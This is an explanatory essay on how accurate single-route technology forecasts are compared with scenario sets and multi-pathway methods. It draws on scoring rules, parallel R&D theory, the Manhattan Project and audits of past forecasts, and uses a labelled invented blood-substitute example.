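# How accurate are technology forecasts built on a single pathway, compared with scenarios and multi-pathway methods?

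## What separates a single-pathway forecast from scenario and multi-pathway methods?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will exist, what it will be able to do and how fast people will adopt it. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which fields of technology would matter militarily, and private firms took it up in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey by the US National Research Council, sorts the methods into four families: expert judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios with simulations. Across these families, some forecasters pick one way of building a technology and estimate when it will arrive, while others describe several futures or combine several ways of building the same thing. People have long argued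 over this choice in forecasts that use the cost of computing to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

### One technology, three forecasts

Take an invented case: a factory-made substitute for donated blood, good enough for an ordinary transfusion. All the figures for it here are imaginary.

One forecaster starts from a costed route, meaning a specified way of building the technology with an estimate of the money or other resources it needs. Her route is to grow red blood cells from stem cells. She estimates that developing the process and the first plant would cost $16 billion in 2026, and that this cost halves every five years. No funder will put up more than $1 billion. The cost falls to that level after four halvings, or 20 years, so the route becomes affordable in 2046, which is her forecast.

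A second team writes three scenarios and assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, ageing populations reduce the number of donors, governments pay for a crash programme, and plants open in the late 2030s. In the second, a patient dies in an early trial and regulators stop the work for a generation. In the third, better screening makes donated blood so safe and plentiful that only patients with rare blood types get the substitute.

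A third forecaster keeps the stem-cell route and adds a second, a chemically altered haemoglobin that carries oxygen without any cells. He gives the stem-cell route a 50% chance of having worked by 2046 and the haemoglobin a 30% chance. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that neither has worked is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of a substitute by at least one route. He repeats the calculation for other years and gets a curve that reaches 10% by 2034, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2070.

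The stem-cell estimate is a single-pathway forecast, which gives a date, sometimes with a range around it. The stories form a scenario set. *Useful global-change scenarios* (Parson, 2008) defines a scenario as a description of possible future conditions that helps people decide under uncertainty. Parson has in mind uncertainties too poorly understood to express as probabilities on known quantities. The curve is a multi-pathway forecast, which models two or more routes and combines them into a probability for each date. Its median is 2041, which means the forecaster thinks arrival is equally likely before or after that date.

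Combining routes has its own drawback. One tool for it is the influence diagram, a network in which nodes stand for decisions or uncertain events and arrows show which events affect which. For the blood substitute, one node might hold the odds that the haemoglobin compound passes its safety trials and another the odds that cell cultures scale up. The National Research Council calls such diagrams an effective way to map the several pathways by which a technology can emerge, but warns that their accuracy depends on the values people assign to the nodes. The best reason for working with a single route, and a respectable one, is that a forecaster may know that route well enough to estimate its cost with some care but have little more than guesses for its rivals.

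Trend extrapolation fits neither description, because the forecaster extends the trend in a measured outcome, such as price per unit, without specifying a technical route. A series for the cost of a calculation can run from the vacuum tubes and relays of ENIAC, a computer of 1946, to modern silicon chips, although the hardware changed completely. The forecaster doesn't have to foresee such changes, but in effect assumes that new routes will keep appearing at about the old rate. The National Research Council warns that the past becomes a poor guide when the forces behind a trend change substantially. A product that does not exist also has no price series, so the forecaster must extend a related measure and guess the level at which the new technology becomes possible. The stem-cell forecaster's five-year halving was a trend too, but it tracked the cost of one process and is no longer useful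 if a different process is adopted instead.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain routes

Suppose the stem-cell forecaster is unsure of her $16 billion estimate and is 80% confident that the true figure lies between $4 billion and $64 billion. The low figure requires two fewer halvings and the high figure two more, which shifts the date by ten years either way, so she now reports a range of 2036 to 2056. This is still a single-pathway forecast, because the range only reflects uncertainty about the cost of one route.

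Modellers have good techniques for representing uncertainty about a model's inputs. Morris, Reilly and colleagues (2022), in *Representing socio-economic uncertainty in human system models*, observe that analyses of energy and emissions typically test only a few alternative assumptions. They instead put probability distributions on inputs such as economic growth and the cost of technology options, and drew samples from those distributions. The technique works as well for a model of one pathway as for a model of ten, so its results are easy to misread. A smooth spread of forecast dates looks like a full account of the forecaster's uncertainty, but its shape doesn't show how many pathways the model includes.

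Uncertainty about which route will work is a separate matter. The haemoglobin compound might pass its trials in 2033, whatever it costs to grow cells. Or cultured cells might prove too short-lived in the body to be useful, and the 2046 forecast would then be wrong whatever the plant cost. Better cost data would narrow the range of 2036 to 2056 but wouldn't change how likely either of these outcomes is. A forecaster can therefore become more precise about her route while learning very little about the arrival date, which is the date the technology first exists by any route.

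### What accuracy can mean

For a median, the natural measure is the error in years. If hospitals get the substitute in 2039, the forecast of 2046 was seven years late and the forecast of 2041 two years late. This measure can mislead if the forecaster reported a mean instead. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", gave 0.05 every time, whatever had happened the day before. Over 100,000 rounds, the pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but a much larger average squared error, 7.61 against 5.07. This happened because absolute error rewards medians, while squared error rewards means, which the statistician was reporting. Gneiting concludes that the forecaster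 must know beforehand which quantity to report or which score will apply.

This problem is worse for dates than for prices. Distributions over arrival dates tend to have a long late tail, and may include some probability that the technology never arrives. In that case there is no mean date, though there may still be a median. If a forecaster gives only "2046", without saying whether it is the median, the most likely year or the year a budget suffices, the size of the forecast's error is ambiguous.

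Many forecasts are lists of dated events, such as "first human trial by 2030", so an evaluator can count the hits. But a forecaster can raise her hit rate by predicting easy things. If she gives probabilities, the usual remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) lists the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes.

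The basic measure for ranges is coverage, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines as the fraction of stated ranges that contain the true value. A forecaster is well calibrated if coverage matches the claim, so that 80% ranges contain about 80% of outcomes. People are poorly calibrated. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which students gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98% sure of, and 42% of the ranges missed. In Yaniv and Foster's own test, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time, and the median respondent would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. These questions had known answers, so the result applies to technology dates only by analogy.

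Forecasters can raise coverage by widening their ranges, so an evaluator who looks only at coverage will always favor wider ones. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes coverage as intuitive "but not a proper score". For example, a forecaster asked for 90% ranges could give an absurdly wide one nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time, and her ranges would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Statisticians therefore ask for ranges as narrow as calibration permits, a principle that *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) adopts from Gneiting's work.

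The interval score puts a number on the trade. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out as

score = (width of the range) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range),

where α is the share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to miss, and a low score is good. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each year of width costs one point and each year of miss costs ten. The table applies the formula to four 80% ranges for the blood substitute, with two possible arrival dates.

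| 80% range | Score if it arrives in 2039 | Score if it arrives in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2042–2050 (stem cells, overconfident about cost) | 38 | 98 |
| 2036–2056 (stem cells, honest about cost) | 20 | 50 |
| 2034–2070 (both routes) | 36 | 46 |
| 2027–2126 (almost anything) | 99 | 99 |

The century-wide range always contains the arrival date, but it scores worst in both columns. The honest single-route range scores better than the two-route range if the substitute arrives in 2039 and slightly worse if it arrives in 2033. Any technology arrives for the first time only once, and one arrival tells evaluators very little about which forecaster had the better method. They need many forecasts, and they learn most by checking the two ends of the ranges separately, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* recommends for finding out which end is wrong. If a forecaster leaves out rival routes,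 too many technologies should arrive before her ranges begin.

Readers push forecasters towards narrow ranges. In one study, Yaniv and Foster told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety per cent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the true number.

### Why scenario sets escape these scores

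None of these measures can be applied directly to the three stories about blood. The set has no median, and a reader who treats the middle story as one adds a judgement the team never made. Parson reports that the teams behind emissions scenarios declined to say whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of the range than at its ends, or how likely they were to fall outside it. They called the scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound". An evaluator can still record whether the outcome fell between the extremes, but has no claimed rate to compare the result with. If seven in ten outcomes fell inside, the ranges would be too narrow for a claimed rate of 95% and too wide for one of 50%, but scenario teams claim neither. Scoring the story nearest the outcome is no better, because a team can improve its score by writing more stories.

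A result that appears in half of a large collection of modelled scenarios does not necessarily have a 50% chance of happening, though it is tempting to read the count that way. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* explains that these collections are "ensembles of opportunity". They contain whatever scenarios modellers happened to produce and submit, with differing purposes and quality, so the counts partly reflect who took part.

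Scenario writers do not aim to predict when events will happen. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate science panel, describes its scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives two purposes for scenarios: exploring which events are plausible and what might follow, and supporting a particular decision. The European Patent Office used its scenarios for the second purpose, as Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*. Its staff rated options such as automatic patent processing and open-source patent systems under every scenario, without attaching dates. Streamlined processing rated well in a world where markets dominate, and open collaboration rated well in a world of shared knowledge. The National Research Council goes further and judges any technology forecast by whether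 it leads to better decisions, treating accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary.

That defence is sound for a patent office choosing among options. It is weaker when readers treat the spread of a scenario set as the full range of what could happen, as they commonly do. Parson accepts that probabilities are unworkable for rich narrative scenarios, but he argues that teams could state them for something like a range of emissions, and that calling a scenario "plausible" already involves an unstated judgement about probability. His argument applies fairly strongly to an arrival date, because a date is a single number and so is closer to a quantity of emissions than to a narrative.

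### Affordable, funded and built

The stem-cell forecaster calculated that a plant would become affordable, at $1 billion, in 2046. It may be built later than that, because someone must also decide to fund it, the cells must work in patients, and construction and approval take time. The substitute may also arrive before 2046 by another route, before anyone needs the plant.

Funding needs separate treatment because forecasters so often leave it as a condition. Suppose a forecaster says that a substitute has a 70% chance of existing by 2040 if governments start a large programme in 2030, and a 10% chance if they do not. To get an unconditional forecast, she must also estimate the probability of the programme. If she puts it at 40%, her unconditional forecast is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. The 70% and the 34% can both be right. If no government funds the programme, the 70% forecast cannot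 be judged right or wrong, but the 34% forecast can still be checked in 2040. A forecaster who makes only conditional forecasts, on conditions that seldom occur, will build up almost no record, although others can still check her inputs, such as whether the cost halved every five years.

Climate science has an established distinction between projections and predictions. The World Bank's climate portal says that projections, unlike predictions, are conditional on assumptions about social, economic and technological developments that may not come true. It adds that a projection "branded 'most likely'" becomes a prediction. The same thing happens to a cost estimate for a single technological route. A forecaster who says only that stem-cell plants will cost $1 billion in 2046 is making a claim about price. If she then calls 2046 the median arrival date, she is also assuming that someone will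 fund the plants, that the biology will work, and that no rival route will get there first.

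## When does an estimate for one route bound the arrival date, and on which side?

In the blood-substitute example, adding the haemoglobin route raised the chance of arrival by 2046 from 50% to 65%. It could not have lowered it. A technology arrives when the first of its routes succeeds, so if T1, T2 and so on are the dates at which the separate routes succeed, the arrival date T is the earliest of them:

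T = min(T1, T2, ...)

The earliest date in a list can't be later than any other date in the list. T is therefore never later than T1, and for any year t

P(T ≤ t) ≥ P(T1 ≤ t).

The chance that the technology exists by year t is at least the chance that route 1 has produced it by then. This holds even if a route never works, because its arrival date can be treated as infinitely late.

The arrival date T is no later than T1 even if the routes are dependent, for example because they need the same scarce material or rest on the same unproven theory. Dependence only affects how much earlier than T1 the technology is likely to arrive. However, the argument does require an accurate distribution for T1. If the forecaster is too optimistic about route 1, the technology can arrive later than her estimate for that route.

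T1 must also be the date for route 1 in a world where people are working on the other routes. Money and engineers that go to route 2 may slow route 1 down. If an estimate assumes that route 1 gets the whole budget when the routes actually share it, the technology can arrive later than estimated.

### How much difference the other routes make

In a hypothetical example, a route's time to success is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median is 30 years and the log standard deviation is ln 2, so one standard deviation either way halves or doubles the time. The route therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of taking between 15 and 60 years.

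Now add a second, independent route with the same distribution. The technology is still missing in a given year only if both routes have yet to succeed, so the median is the year in which

(chance that one route has not yet succeeded)² = 0.5.

That chance must be 70.7%, so each route has a 29.3% chance of having succeeded. This point is 0.545 standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve, so the median is 30 × 2^(−0.545), or 20.6 years. With three routes, each needs only a 20.6% chance of having succeeded, and the median is 17.0 years. The second route brings the median forward by 9.4 years and the third by another 3.6.

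These figures assume that the two routes are independent. If they are fully correlated, they succeed on the same day and the median stays at 30. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, the median is about 23.

A second route can shorten the median time to arrival even if it looks slower than the main one. If the main route has a median of 30 years and the second has a median of 60 with the same spread, the combined median is a little under 27. Both times are so uncertain that the slower-looking route has a fair chance of finishing first. If the log standard deviation were half as large, two routes with 30-year medians would have a combined median of about 25 years. If each route took exactly 30 years, adding a second would make no difference.

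Other errors push the date later. If the single route has only a 70% chance of ever working, the median arrival time is about 44 years, when 0.7 × (chance of success by that year, if the route works) = 0.5. Two independent routes of this kind have a median of 26 years, with a 9% chance that neither ever works. If instead everything takes 50% longer than planned, one route that is certain to work has a median of 45 years, and two have a median of about 31. The table gives the median in years for each combination.

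| Independent routes | As planned | 70% chance of ever working | 50% longer than planned | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30.0 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 66.6 |
| Two | 20.6 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 39.0 |
| Three | 17.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 |

A forecaster who estimates one route and assumes it will go to plan reports the top-left figure, 30 years. That estimate is nearly right for two routes that overrun, and for three that overrun and may fail. It is more than a decade too late for three routes that go to plan, and less than half the true median for one route that overruns and may fail.

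### Upper bound, lower bound or median

The estimate for one route is an upper bound on the arrival date if the route is known to work, the costing is complete, and someone will pay for it, because another route can then only bring the date forward. The bound is normally soft, meaning that it probably holds but its assumptions could fail. The assumption that the route works is often the weakest. It is safest when somebody has already built the technology and price is the only remaining obstacle. The stem-cell route to a blood substitute was not known to work, because nobody knew whether the cells would last in the body.

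Even when all the conditions hold, 30 years is only an upper bound on the *median* arrival date. Route 1 alone has an even chance of taking longer. A forecaster who wants a date by which the technology will very likely have arrived needs a high percentile of T1, such as the 90th, which is 73 years for this route. With one independent rival route that has the same distribution, the chance of arrival within 73 years is 99%.

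The estimate for route 1 tends to be a lower bound on the arrival date if it omits necessary steps and no rival route exists. The technology then arrives only when route 1 succeeds, which requires completing the omitted steps too. The estimate could still be too late, because the included steps may go faster than the forecaster expected.

Choosing the most promising route makes this worse. Suppose two routes would each take exactly 30 years, and a forecaster's estimates of them are wrong by random factors with the same spread as before. If she reports the lower estimate, the same arithmetic gives it a median of 20.6 years, but the technology still arrives in year 30. Her forecast is typically about nine years too early, because the two estimates differ only through her errors.

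The estimate is a fair median only if the errors offset each other. This requires an overrun of about 46% with two independent routes, about 76% with three, and only about 31% with two routes that have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. Anyone who offers a single-route date as a median is therefore making a claim about how many rival routes there are, how closely they are related and how much the estimate leaves out. The errors need not be the same size, though there is some reason to hope they cancel, since a young technology tends to have both many candidate routes and many undiscovered difficulties. Even if the medians agree, the ranges may differ. The 80% range is 12 to 73 years for the single route as planned, and about 14 to 63 years for two routes that overrun by half.

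Much of the dispute over Bio Anchors is about which of these descriptions fits it. In that 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when advanced AI would arrive, based on the computation needed to train it.

### Why developers run routes side by side

The figures for several routes assume that people work on all of them at once, but often they don't. For the two routes with a 70% chance of ever working, the median is about 42 years if a dead end on route 1 becomes apparent only after 30 years and nobody starts route 2 until then. That is much closer to the 44 years for a single route than to the 26 years for two routes pursued at once.

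Nelson (1959), an economist at the RAND Corporation, considered the case for starting several routes together clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system (*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*). Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reconstructs and criticises a numerical illustration that Nelson published in 1961.

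In Nelson's illustration, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good or poor. Developing a good design takes another 20 months and $50 million, while developing a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64%, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype also lowers the expected total cost, because the Air Force is less likely to have to develop a poor design.

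Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of building prototypes one at a time, in which the Air Force could drop a poor one and then try another. The table compares this option with Nelson's strategies. The medians, and the figures for three prototypes at once, follow from the same assumptions.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 70 months |
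| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 40 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 40 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 60 months |

The second prototype shortens the expected time by about seven months but the median by 30, because it raises the chance of a quick result from below 50% to above 50%. If the Air Force were secretly building two designs, a forecaster who followed only one and gave its median would predict a date that was far too late.

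The last row shows that trying routes one after another costs less. That strategy is best if delay costs little, but if each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, Nelson's best choice is three prototypes at once. Scherer finds more generally that developers should run more approaches in parallel when success would bring greater benefits or when each approach is less likely to work. In one of his examples, each project has only a 5% chance of success, but a developer can reach a 95% chance overall by running 60 projects. The cheapest schedule starts 6 in the first period and 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow.

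Rival routes therefore matter most in forecasting technologies that people badly want soon. Scherer cites well-known cases of developers pursuing several routes, including Thomas Edison's reported test of 1,600 filament materials for the electric lamp, but acknowledges that nobody has systematic evidence on how common this strategy is.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case is the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which engineers had to separate from the far more common uranium-238, or plutonium, which they had to make in a nuclear reactor. In 1941 nobody had done either on an industrial scale.

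The first serious forecast came in July 1941 from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists set up by the British government, and it followed a single route. According to the US Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), the committee dismissed plutonium, the centrifuge, thermal diffusion and electromagnetic separation. It backed gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. In its report, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, the committee estimated that a plant would cost about £5 million and expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943, assuming "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character".

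The Americans pursued several methods at once. In May 1942 James Conant, who headed the National Defense Research Committee, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the director of the government's wartime science office. Conant thought that five methods looked about equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Dropping some of them at that stage might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Nelson 1959). The committee reviewing the programme that month could not pick a leading method either, and recommended moving all the methods it was considering (four, by the Department of Energy's count) towards full production.

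A declassified wartime report in the National Security Archive put the cost of a diffusion plant at $150 million, a pile plant at $100 million and a small electromagnetic plant at $10 million. In December 1942 Bush told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but were unlikely to come sooner. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended. The uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, more than a year and a half after the date the MAUD Committee had given for its material.

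Bush has an advantage in this comparison because he was writing 17 months after the British and had seen much more research. As recently as March 1942, he had told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. Still, the MAUD date shows that an estimate for one route can be too early even when other routes exist and have almost unlimited money. Unforeseen difficulties delayed all the routes. The gaseous diffusion team could not make a good enough barrier, and by mid-1944 even the British had given up on the method. At the electromagnetic plant, vacuum tanks leaked, magnet coils shorted, and the first four production units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

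Some problems affected every route, so the routes were far from independent. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recounts that in October 1942 Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. In July 1943 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimated. An increase like that makes every T in the list later, so having more routes offers little protection.

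Accounts differ on whether gaseous diffusion contributed to the first atomic bombs. According to Nelson, the electromagnetic method looked relatively unpromising early on but produced the material for the first bombs, while gaseous diffusion, the early favourite, yielded no appreciable quantities until after the war. Scherer notes that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and that gaseous diffusion did contribute to the Hiroshima bomb. Lenfle's account supports Scherer's and explains how gaseous diffusion contributed. The routes competed until mid-1944, when none was producing enough enriched uranium. The managers then added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier set aside, and began to connect the plants. By April 1945 they had confirmed the best arrangement, in which thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further and the electromagnetic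 plant completed the enrichment.

In the formula T = min(T1, T2, ...), this chain of plants is one more route with its own date, but nobody had listed it in 1942. A forecaster who counts the known routes will tend to undercount, because developers under pressure combine old routes into new ones.

Groves had trouble judging which route would be first. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he dated the two bomb designs separately. He expected the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, in about August 1945. He no longer hoped that the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core, would be ready by late spring, so he based his plans on the gun type. The device tested in July used implosion.

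### Multiplying the steps along one route

Some forecasters divide a route into steps, guess the chance of each and multiply. Seven steps with a 95% chance each give 0.95^7, or 70%, the figure used for the uncertain route above. At best, this is the chance that one route works. Treating it as the chance that the technology arrives assumes that no other route exists, which is a separate mistake from getting the steps wrong. If two independent routes each have a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 91%.

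A single-route estimate is further off when each step is less likely to succeed. If each of seven steps has an 80% chance, the route has a 21% chance of success, and adding a complete second route with the same odds raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 38%. But developers rarely need a complete second route, because they can replace the step that fails. If every step has an independent backup method that also has an 80% chance, each step succeeds with probability 96% and the whole chain with probability 75%. A forecast of 21% would then be too low by a factor of more than three, even though the 80% estimate for each original step was correct.

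The plutonium project replaced its first choice of method at three stages and still produced a working bomb. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plants, first ranked helium as the best coolant for the reactor and water as the fourth best, then adopted a water-cooled design after new calculations by the physicist Enrico Fermi. To extract the plutonium, the chemists gave priority to a process based on lanthanum fluoride, but DuPont chose bismuth phosphate in 1943. Los Alamos planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb until measurements in 1944 showed that it would never work, and then turned to implosion, the backup. The true probability that all three original favourites would work was therefore zero, so multiplying their chances would not have given a forecaster the project's chance of success.

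Multiplying the steps' chances also gives the wrong answer when the steps are related, unless each factor is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose there is an even chance that a programme is well run, in which case each of seven steps has a 95% chance of success, and otherwise each has a 65% chance. The average is 80% per step, and multiplying seven of those gives 21% again. The true chance that all seven succeed is the average of 0.95^7 and 0.65^7, or about 37%. A team that has completed six steps is probably well run, so its chance at the seventh is better than 80%.

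Multiplying the probabilities of a route's steps can also give too high a chance of success, because the forecaster may miss some steps. Missing steps can also make the estimated arrival date too early. If the route has twelve steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the forecaster counts only seven, the estimate will be 70% instead of 54%.

Forecasters can multiply by the probability of a step that every route requires. Every atomic bomb, for example, needed a fast chain reaction in its core, however its builders obtained the fissile material. Suppose such a step has a 90% chance of success, and each of two independent routes has a 70% chance of supplying the rest. The chance that at least one route works is 91%, so the chance of arrival is 0.9 × 0.91, or 82%. Counting only one route gives 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%.

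## What do audits of large numbers of past technology forecasts show?

Most technologies would arrive earlier than forecast if rival routes usually saved more time than overruns added, and later if the reverse were true. One case, such as the atomic bomb, can't establish which is more common, so several researchers have collected hundreds of old forecasts and checked them against what happened.

One of the larger audits is *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, carried out for the US Defense Department. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to the industry website New Space Economy. They judged 2,092 precise enough to assess and managed to verify 1,055.

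Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reported on an earlier round that covered about 300 forecasts. They tested whether nine attributes of a forecast influenced its accuracy, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

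The foundation Open Philanthropy then paid for a third audit, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which covered only forecasts that looked ahead ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. Mullins's team verified 435 forecasts, of which 128 concerned technology and the rest concerned subjects such as population, the economy and energy.

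A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded, and the technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. The table gives the results for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts, after Mullins removed a few outliers.

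| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event happened at some point | Average miss | Average direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years | 0.6 years later than forecast |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years | 0.4 years sooner |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years | 1.4 years sooner |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years | 0.8 years sooner |
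| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years | 6.3 years sooner |

The last two columns cover only events that happened. Quantitative trends again have the highest success rate, but the earlier finding about experts is reversed. Only a third of the events that experts predicted happened, the lowest share of the five. Almost all of these expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the reversal may reflect that study more than experts in general. Still, the second sample does not support the earlier pattern, in which experts were better at predicting whether an event would happen and trends were better at predicting when.

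### Early or late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. The 2012 audit, which covered more than three times as many forecasts, found that they were more likely to put it too late, according to the main findings reproduced in *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. In 2018 Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found an even split.

The 2012 result appears to support the view that forecast dates are upper bounds, and the other two appear to count against it. But all three leave out forecasts of events that have not happened, because there is no actual date to compare with the forecast. Forecasts that were much too optimistic are the most likely to be left out.

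The effect can be large even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose forecasters give the correct median for many technologies with the same distribution as the earlier hypothetical route, whose median was 30 years, and an evaluator checks them all after 40 years. By then 66% of the technologies exist. Half of the whole set arrived before year 30, so about three quarters of those that exist arrived earlier than the forecast median. Judging only by the technologies that exist, the evaluator would report that forecasters are far too pessimistic.

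Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's 2018 statistical analysis, 236 were of events that have a date in her figures. The events in the other 187, or 44%, had not happened. She also excluded twelve forecasts as outliers because their timing errors exceeded 23 years, and the sign she gives those errors indicates that the events came late. If the 236 dated errors split evenly between early and late, and every missing event counts as late, then 305 of the 423 forecasts, or 72%, were too optimistic. This is an overcount because many of the forecasts were about quantities, such as a growth rate, which can be wrong without being late. The true share of optimistic forecasts is probably between 50% and 72%.

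The predicted events that never happened are better evidence than the even split against treating forecasts as upper bounds in general. An upper bound should rarely fail. If close to half of the predicted events never happened, a reader who took each date as the latest likely one would often have been wrong, whatever the balance of errors among the rest.

These findings are consistent with the arithmetic of the earliest route, which makes an estimate an upper bound only under strict conditions. Few of the audited forecasts came with any guarantee that those conditions held, and many were not about a single route. An expert who predicted in 1964 that automated translation would exist by 1975 may already have allowed for every way of achieving it that she could think of, so her date could be too early or too late. The audits do show that a date should not be called conservative merely because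 it is a technology forecast and technologies often surprise people.

### How much the ranking of methods is worth

The 2012 and 2018 audits both group scenarios with war games and similar exercises. In 2012, forecasts in this category did better than a random guess, but not significantly so, while six of the eight methods did significantly better. In 2018, quantitative trends beat scenarios by 49% to 31%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009), but did not significantly outperform models or qualitative trends.

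To score a scenario document, Mullins's team had to extract its dated statements and mark each one as a prediction, which its writers may not have intended. The scores therefore don't establish that a trend is a better guide than a set of scenarios.

The effect of a method is also hard to separate from the effect of the documents that used it. All the forecasts from qualitative trends came from one NASA report. Those from quantitative trends came from three documents, with success rates of 68% for a NASA study of space, 43% for United Nations projections of urban population and 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture. The spread among these three rates is more than twice the gap between trends and scenarios. Forecasts in the same document tend to share assumptions and so succeed or fail together, but the significance tests treat each forecast as independent, which makes the p-value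 of 0.009 too low.

Mullins's claim that all seven methods in the 2018 audit beat an uninformed guess is weaker still. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether each method did significantly worse than that. None did, and she took this as evidence that all of them did better. But expert judgement scored 17%, which is below the guess, though by a small enough margin to be due to chance. Scenarios, models and both kinds of trend would pass a test of whether they did significantly better than the guess, but expert judgement would not.

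In 2018, Mullins found that success rates did not fall at longer ranges, with 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that long-range forecasts do worse, because the margin of error allowed grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast must be right to within three years, while a 30-year forecast may miss by nine. The 30-year forecasts could therefore succeed as often as the ten-year ones with errors three times as large in years.

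Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 audit for Open Philanthropy, thought little could be learned from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) argues that the first problem is the vagueness of the forecasts themselves. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard given for reliability. Another from the same year was that a central data store with wide access would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

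Vague wording probably makes forecasts look too late more often than too early, because an evaluator who looks for the first thing that fits a loose description will tend to find an early match. Mullins reports that several predictions in the 1964 RAND study seemed to have come true before anyone made them. One was for a light rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984, which sounds like the bazooka of 1942. This may partly explain why the expert forecasts in her table look late by an average of more than six years.

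Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecasters also almost never said how confident they were, so these audits can't test calibration.

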